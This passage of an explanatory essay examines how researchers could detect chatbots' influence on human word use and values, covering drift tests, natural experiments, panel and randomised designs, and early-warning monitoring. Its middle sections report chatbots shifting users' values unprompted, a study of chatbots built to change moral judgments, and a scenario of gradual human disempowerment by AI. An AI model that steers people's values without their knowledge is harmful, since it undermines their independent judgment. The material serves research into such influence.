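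The alternative to drift is selection, a consistent bias towards one form. People may find a form easier to say or more prestigious, or a chatbot may keep showing it to them. Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, tested for selection in American texts from 1810 to 2009. They tracked 36 verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck". If *v*ᵢ is the share of one form at time *t*ᵢ, they calculated each change as

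*Y*ᵢ = (*v*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ₋₁)/√[2*v*ᵢ₋₁(1 − *v*ᵢ₋₁)(*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁)]

The division puts the changes on a common scale, because drift moves a share further when the two forms are equally common and when more time passes. Under drift alone, the values of *Y* should average about zero, so the test rejects drift if their average is too far from zero.

The test rejected drift for only six of the 36 verbs. Four were moving towards the irregular form (lit, woke, snuck and dove) and two towards the regular one (weaved and smelled). Some of these may be false positives. At a 5% error rate, chance alone would produce about two, and the researchers put the expected share of false discoveries at 30%. For most of the verbs, including the change from "spilt" to "spilled", drift was enough to explain the change. Selection may still have affected these verbs, since the test can miss a weak bias among random changes.

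### Why the test depends on how researchers group the years

A verb may appear only a few times in some years, so researchers group years into bins before applying the test. Newberry and colleagues chose bins that each contained about the same number of uses. For "light", the first bin covered 1810 to 1863 and the last covered 1994 to 2009.

Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis with 13 ways of grouping the years into bins. Most groupings still showed selection in three to seven verbs, so the general conclusion held, but the verbs weren't always the same. "Sneak" showed selection in almost all groupings where each bin had the same number of uses, but in none where each bin covered the same length of time. "Wed" was consistent with drift in the original grouping but not when the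 number of bins doubled.

Combining years smooths out random movements, so drift can look like a steady trend or, as Newberry's team had themselves shown, a smooth S-shaped curve. It also leaves fewer data points, so the test can miss a real change that happens quickly. In simulations with very strong selection and only ten bins, the test failed to detect the selection more than 90% of the time.

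This test is poorly suited to chatbot words. Karjus and colleagues warn that it can fail when a word is almost absent and then suddenly becomes more common. If selection first increases a word's use and then reduces it, as may have happened with "delve", the test is likely to indicate drift. The test also needs a complete set of forms that can express the same meaning. The only obvious alternative to "snuck" is "sneaked", but "delve" might replace "explore", "examine", "look into" or nothing.

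Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, tested the same verbs with a closer approximation to the Wright–Fisher model than the original test used. The results for some verbs still varied with the grouping, which they regard as a feature of the data. The method also recovered the dates of Spanish spelling reforms from word frequencies alone. It could be tried on a set of chatbot words to see what date it gives. Spelling reforms are an easier case, though, because an authority prescribes one of two forms with exactly the same meaning.

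Drift could explain the rise of any one rare word, but it's a much worse explanation for the pattern in podcasts, where 28 of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT rose relative to their counterfactuals. If each word were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 28 would rise by chance about once in 1,700 times. The words aren't fully independent, so the true odds are less extreme, but there's no reason to expect drift to raise ChatGPT's words in particular.

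### A late release in Australia

The best comparison groups come from accidents of timing. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts petitions with an OpenAI model. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the delay to estimate the tool's effect:

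| Measure | Typical value before the tool | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 110 | +54 |
| School grade needed to read it | 8 | +1.5 |
| Lexical diversity | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.24 | +0.06 |

Petitions in the four countries followed parallel trends before the tool arrived. People who wrote petitions both before and after it arrived showed similar changes, so new writers don't explain the results. The longer, more elaborate petitions were no more likely to attract signatures or comments.

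The main comparison depends heavily on Australia, which held a national referendum during those weeks. The referendum could have affected what Australians petitioned about, but a synthetic control that also used New Zealand and India gave similar results.

This is strong evidence that a chatbot built into a website changes what people publish there. Corpus and colleagues estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions by users with access to it, so most of the effect comes from people using it directly. The design cancels out the influence of ChatGPT, which people in all four countries could already use.

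### Italy's ban and service outages

Italy banned ChatGPT over data privacy on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. The paper warns that developers in the three countries may differ in ways that bias the comparison.

Some users also evaded the ban. A VPN can make a user appear to be in another country, and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that the share of Google searches about VPNs was 20.6 percentage points higher in Italy than expected in the first working week of the ban. An early analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found a sizeable but brief fall in output, and attributed the recovery to users getting round the block.

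Italy's ban on ChatGPT could help separate direct use of chatbots from changes in how people write on their own, because most people would have had to write unaided from one day to the next. If the words chatbots favour had immediately fallen back to their old level in Italian emails or news, people could have internalised hardly any of the rise. But ChatGPT was only four months old, so these words had not yet risen much, and research on the ban seems to have measured how much people produced rather than how they worded it.

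A month is also too short to measure slow changes in speech. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" reached 44% above its counterfactual after a little over a year, or about 2.4% a month if the growth was steady. A perfectly enforced ban might therefore have left use of an Italian equivalent about 2.4% lower than it would otherwise have been. For that gap to be statistically significant, researchers would need roughly 27,000 uses of the word from Italy and as many from the comparison country, both before and during the ban. For a word as rare as "delve", that means about a million hours of speech in each country and period. After screening for unscripted speech, Yakura's team had 737,083 hours to analyse, from more than nine years of podcasts. Combining many words would help, but the average marker word grew by only about 0.6% a month.

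Service outages have the same limits on a smaller scale. Their timing has little to do with what people want to write, and they happen repeatedly, so researchers could compare forum posts written during outages with posts from the same hours a week earlier. This could show how much of the chatbot style in quick, informal writing comes from direct use. It wouldn't work for journal papers, which take months to write, or for habits that outlast a few hours offline. People can also now switch to another company's chatbot during an outage.

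### Following the same people

A panel study follows the same people over time, so newcomers can't explain a change. Li and colleagues did this for scientific writing and found that 77% of the authors they followed had higher AI scores in their later papers. But those authors may have been using a chatbot directly.

Podcast speech would be a better test, because many hosts must have recorded conversations both before and after 2022. Neither Yakura's team nor Anderson's tracked individual speakers, but voice-recognition software could identify the same host across hundreds of episodes. If the same hosts said "meticulous" more often after 2022, a change in who was speaking couldn't explain the increase.

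A panel still doesn't show what changed the hosts. They also grew older, became more experienced and followed the same news as everyone else. Records of when each host started using a chatbot would help, since any effect should appear after that date. But people choose when to start, and someone who takes a job at a technology company may start using a chatbot and pick up new vocabulary in the same month.

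### Randomised access

If researchers randomly choose who gets a chatbot, ambition or a new job can't explain the difference between the groups. Companies already run such experiments. Change.org tested its petition tool on some of its users for 26 weeks before the full launch. Corpus and colleagues had to leave the 82,504 petitions from that period out of their estimates because they didn't know which users had access. With the company's records, they could have compared users with and without the tool in the same country and week.

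Existing randomised experiments on wording have mostly lasted minutes, and the two-week trial of giving up AI assistants didn't measure speech. A trial of how chatbots affect language would need to last months and record people talking without a chatbot. Keeping a comparison group away from every chatbot for that long would be difficult, so it might be easier to assign groups to different chatbots, each of which uses certain words more often than the others do.

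Researchers would also have to choose whether to randomise individuals or whole offices. In the invented example above, giving chatbots to random individuals in an office would reveal the 2 extra uses that come from a person's own chatbot, but not the influence of colleagues. Giving them to everyone in some offices and no one in others would reveal all 5 extra uses, if people talked only to their colleagues. A third set of offices, where half the staff had access, would show how much the other half picked up from them. Words that travel between offices through friends, films and the news would still reach the comparison group, so the trial would underestimate the total effect.

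## Whether monitoring could serve as an early warning

Podcasters do no harm by saying "meticulous", but researchers count such words partly because they might reveal a broader influence while it is still small. Yakura and colleagues describe changes in spoken vocabulary as a possible "early indicator" of chatbots' effect on culture.

One outcome to warn of is a loss of cultural variety, as people's language, tastes and opinions become more alike. Individuals may have little reason to prevent this. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), a mathematical study of shared chatbots, compares how much conformity is best for each writer with how much is best for society. The two can differ because a writer who imitates the chatbot gets clearer prose, while everyone is affected by the loss of variety.

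A few AI companies could instead shift people's values without anyone noticing, perhaps not even the companies themselves. OpenAI's goblins show that a developer can spread a habit by accident. People soon spotted the goblins, but a slight preference for ambition over family duty across millions of conversations about careers would be much harder to see.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. It holds that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, the systems could drift away from what people want. Drift in one would worsen drift in the others, as when companies use their wealth to change the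 law. Eventually people might be unable to meet even their basic needs.

The most relevant argument here is about culture. Every idea has so far needed people to spread it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems also create, select and pass on ideas, a harmful one could keep spreading despite the damage it does to people. AI could also speed up cultural change, leaving societies less time to develop the kind of resistance they slowly developed to spam email.

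Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice their influence over culture shrinking, because culture could still appear to flourish. They therefore call for measures such as the share of widely consumed content that people create, and for early-warning indicators of feedback loops. They acknowledge that such measures often lack an outside reference point.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum, disputes much of this. It argues that if people still own most of the wealth, they will decide which culture succeeds by choosing what to consume. It also argues that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, that others will copy those who flourish, and that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond.

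Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. Real societies argue, organise and resist. The move away from the word "delve" may be a small example of resistance.

These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but monitoring could still be useful because people can respond only to what they notice. Authors started to avoid "delve" after researchers drew attention to it, whereas only 3% of participants in the picture game mentioned the chatbot's choice of synonyms.

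### Lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how beliefs could become stuck. People tell a chatbot their opinions, its developer trains the next version on them, and that version repeats them to users. Each user takes the reply as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects what they and others said earlier. Users become more confident, and the cycle repeats.

In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's reported belief a weight of *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of *λ*₂. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the influence of old evidence by

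(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂

With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product of the three numbers is exactly 1. If both weights rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after ten round trips the old evidence counts 6.7 times as much as it did at first. New observations add up only at a steady rate, so they can never correct the early errors. If both weights fall to 0.09, the product is 0.81, so the old evidence fades and the group reaches the truth.

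The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a belief in this model is "false" if it misses the exact answer by even a tiny amount. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking moves beliefs back towards the truth.

In one simulation, 100 people repeatedly consulted an AI authority that knew the group's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near one extreme. However, the same small OpenAI model generated both the people's and the authority's responses, so the convergence may reflect how that model revises opinions.

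Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 ChatGPT conversations held through a third-party website over about a year. The researchers arranged 5.4 million concepts from these conversations in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch, and measured how widely users' messages ranged across it. For moral, political and religious concepts, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity fell with these updates, but only two significantly.

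The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Messages also show what people ask about, which may differ from what they believe. If a new version wrote better school essays, for example, more students might ask it similar questions.

### What an early warning requires

Word counts can warn of lost variety or shifting values only if four things are true:

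1. Changes in wording show that chatbots influence how people speak and write unaided.
2. Values can travel by the same channel.
3. Words change before values do.
4. The signal arrives while people can still act on it.

The picture game and the podcast study together are good evidence for the first. The other three need more than word counts.

### Whether values can travel like words

A chatbot's values could affect even people who never use one, if values spread as words do in Yakura and colleagues' network model. In that model, a hub always uses a favoured synonym. A speaker usually copies a neighbour, but has a 0.5% chance of resetting instead, and then a 10% chance of choosing the hub's synonym.

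A rough calculation shows what drives the result. Speakers linked to the hub have seven neighbours including the hub, so they copy it about one time in seven. If the hub reaches a share *f* of the population, about *h* = *f*/7 of all speakers copy it in each generation. With *ε* as the probability of a reset, and assuming that the population mixes evenly, the long-run share using the favoured synonym is

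*x* = (0.1*ε* + *h*)/(*ε* + *h*)

| Speakers linked to the hub | Long-run share, resets at 0.5% | Long-run share, resets at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 21% | 11% |
| 2% | 43% | 15% |
| 5% | 63% | 21% |
| 10% | 77% | 30% |

When resets are rare, a hub linked to one speaker in ten raises the synonym's share from 10% to about 77%, so most people who adopt it have no link to the hub. These figures are somewhat too high, because some of the hub's influence goes to clusters of people who already use the synonym. If resets are ten times as common, the same hub raises the share much less. The model therefore predicts a large effect for habits people keep and a small one for habits they soon drop.

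It also assumes that the hub never changes its preference, that nobody avoids a word because the hub uses it, and that people have no reason of their own to prefer either option. These assumptions are reasonable for "mug" and "cup", but less so for values, because someone who starts to put a career before family has to reconcile that with promises, habits and other people's expectations.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether an ordinary conversation with a chatbot can shift people's values. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read about a real person's dilemma, wrote advice and completed a questionnaire about their values. In the second round, some participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting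 any values. A control group read a fixed set of considerations written by AI.

Users of all three chatbots shifted towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the control group. The difference had almost disappeared by the next round, which involved no chatbot. Participants' advice also contained words and ideas from their own conversations, but the researchers found no sign that different people's advice had become more alike.

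A chatbot can shift the values people express even when nobody has asked it to persuade them, but this shift faded within one task. In the network model, it would behave like a habit that is often reset. Daily conversations might renew the shift before it fades, but a single session can't test this. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to change moral judgments had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

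### Whether words change first, and soon enough

No study seems to have tested whether changes in wording come before changes in values. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment picked up words and shifted their priorities in the same short session. Bekkerman and colleagues found many changes in word frequency in scientific papers, but little sign that research topics were converging faster. That could mean words change first, or that only the words will change.

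A better test would record what each chatbot favours and then follow its users. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026), a theoretical paper on language change, proposes testing whether a model's linguistic preferences predict later human usage. Researchers could also track values with the same design. If users of one chatbot picked up its words in the first year and its values in the second, word counts would be a useful early warning of changes in values.

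Finding no change in people's word use wouldn't rule out other kinds of influence. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words typical of earlier models, but a chatbot with a plain style could still sway people's decisions.

Yakura and colleagues also published their first results too late for an early warning. The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and was already declining when the results appeared later that year. A monitoring system that was already running could have reported the rise sooner.

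How much delay matters depends on the problem. A developer can correct a model's odd habit in its next version, as OpenAI tried to do with goblins. Lock-in is by definition hard to reverse, so a warning would have to come before a tipping point. Kulveit and colleagues list where such points lie as an open question.

### How much text an alarm needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a 20% rise in the use of a word that people say three times per million words. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% statistical power).

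If the word occurs *n*₁ times in one period and *n*₂ times in an equal amount of text from a later period, the standard error of the logarithm of *n*₂/*n*₁ is about

√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

For 80% power, the true change must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% threshold plus 0.84 for the power). A 20% rise is a change of ln(1.2), or 0.182, so the standard error can't be more than 0.065. With *n*₂ equal to 1.2 × *n*₁, this requires

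*n*₁ = (1 + 1/1.2)/0.065² ≈ 430

At three uses per million words, 430 occurrences take about 144 million words per period, or 16,000 hours of speech at 150 words a minute. Pooling several words reduces this a lot. The table assumes that each word occurs three times per million:

| Words tracked | Rise in their combined use | Occurrences needed in first period | Text per period | Speech per period |
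|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 430 | 144 million words | 16,000 hours |
| 20 | 20% | 430 | 7 million words | 800 hours |
| 20, of which only 10 rise by 20% | 10% | 1,650 | 27 million words | 3,100 hours |
| 1 | 7% | 3,300 | 1.1 billion words | 123,000 hours |
| 20 | 7% | 3,300 | 55 million words | 6,100 hours |

The 7% rows matter most because the average word in the top 1% of ChatGPT's preferences grew by roughly that much each year in podcasts, relative to its counterfactual. Yakura and colleagues' collection averages about 6,600 hours a month. At that volume, one month from each of two successive years would be just enough to detect a 7% rise if 20 words were pooled, but a single word would require about a year and a half of recordings for each period.

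These are minimum figures because they treat every use as independent, even when one guest repeats a word. Pooling words can also hide changes, since a fall in "delve" can cancel out a rise in "boast".

### False alarms

A monitoring system tests the same question repeatedly, so false alarms add up. With a 5% significance threshold and independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, in a year and 95% in five years. Over a decade, 120 tests would produce about six false alarms, so if there were one real shift in that time, most of the alarms would be false.

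Researchers can keep the risk of a false alarm over the whole year below 5% by dividing the 5% threshold by 12, but the number of occurrences they need for the same power then rises from 430 to about 760.

Tracking many words or features separately creates the same problem within a single month. Hubarava and Ineichen used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false positives among the flagged results. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th of *m* values with 0.05 × *k*/*m*. Suppose five features have *p*-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.020, 0.041 and 0.300. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three features. Testing each feature at the 5% level would have flagged four. A monitoring system must also allow for repeating the tests every month, which correcting for the number of features doesn't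 do.

Monitoring can serve as an early warning only if analysts decide what counts as an alarm before seeing the data. They should publish the word list, the threshold and the planned response in advance. For example, they might commit to investigating if the combined frequency of the listed words stays at least 10% above the level expected without chatbots for three months in two languages. The first response could be a survey of people's values, because a word count alone would be too weak a reason to change policy.

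### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, was a famous attempt to use language as an early warning. It estimated flu levels from people's searches. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with official records of doctor visits and chose the 45 that together fitted the records best. Google Flu Trends could produce estimates within about a day, while the official figures took a week or two.

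Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009. In early 2013, it estimated more than twice as many flu-related doctor visits as the official figures showed. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the previous 108 weeks. A simple projection from official figures that were a few weeks old was more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

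There were so many candidate terms that some, such as searches about winter sports, were bound to match past flu seasons by coincidence. Google also kept changing its search engine. When it began to suggest related health searches, searches for flu treatments could rise even if no more people were ill. News coverage of flu probably had a similar effect.

Marker words have the same weaknesses as Google's flu estimates. Researchers often choose words whose use has already risen, developers keep changing the models, and news stories about "delve" affect how people use it. Critics found the errors in Google's estimates by comparing them with doctors' records. Word counts used to measure values can't be checked this way unless someone also measures the values directly.

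### A workable system

A monitoring system would need new word lists whenever widely used models change. Researchers could have each new model edit human texts from before ChatGPT, then choose words based only on the model's preferences, before looking at how often people use them. They should run the old and new lists side by side for a while, so that a change of list doesn't look like a change in speech. Statisticians do something similar when they update the basket of goods in a price index. Hubarava and Ineichen recommend tracking many features of writing rather than a fixed set of words. This would also make it harder to defeat the system by avoiding a few notorious words.

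Monitoring should rely mainly on unscripted speech, ideally from the same shows each year. Whenever the transcription software improves, researchers should retranscribe the old recordings with it. Covering several languages would help rule out local causes and might reveal delays like the one between English and Korean abstracts.

Yearly surveys of values and norms would show whether changes in wording predict changes in either. Without them, the system could repeat Google's mistake for years unnoticed.

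AI companies' usage data could reveal changes that never appear in public speech. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, tracked signs that users were losing their independent judgment. The share of conversations with a moderately vulnerable user reached about 4% by November 2025. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs began to rise markedly in June 2025. These trends could reflect a change in who uses the chatbot or which conversations the researchers sampled. Companies could learn more by randomly assigning users to different versions of the chatbot, as Qiu and colleagues suggest. Outside researchers could run smaller trials with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

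*Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy proposal, would combine several measures into a Cultural Human Influence Index for each country or region:

index = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity

The first three components measure how much people still create popular culture, decide what others see, and interact with each other rather than with AI. The fourth compares the diversity of AI-generated and AI-selected culture with that of earlier human-made culture. The weights add up to 1, and each country or region would set its own.

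A single index is easy to report, but a rise in one component can hide a fall in another. With equal weights, the index wouldn't change if diversity fell from 0.8 to 0.6 while production rose from 0.6 to 0.8. Publishing the four components separately would show both changes.

No organisation appears to run a complete early-warning system. Pew Research Center has counted AI text on the web, Bekkerman and colleagues offer their study as a foundation for monitoring science, and research on chatbot conversations shows what usage data can add. These projects don't share a word list or an alarm threshold, and nobody has the job of responding to an alarm.
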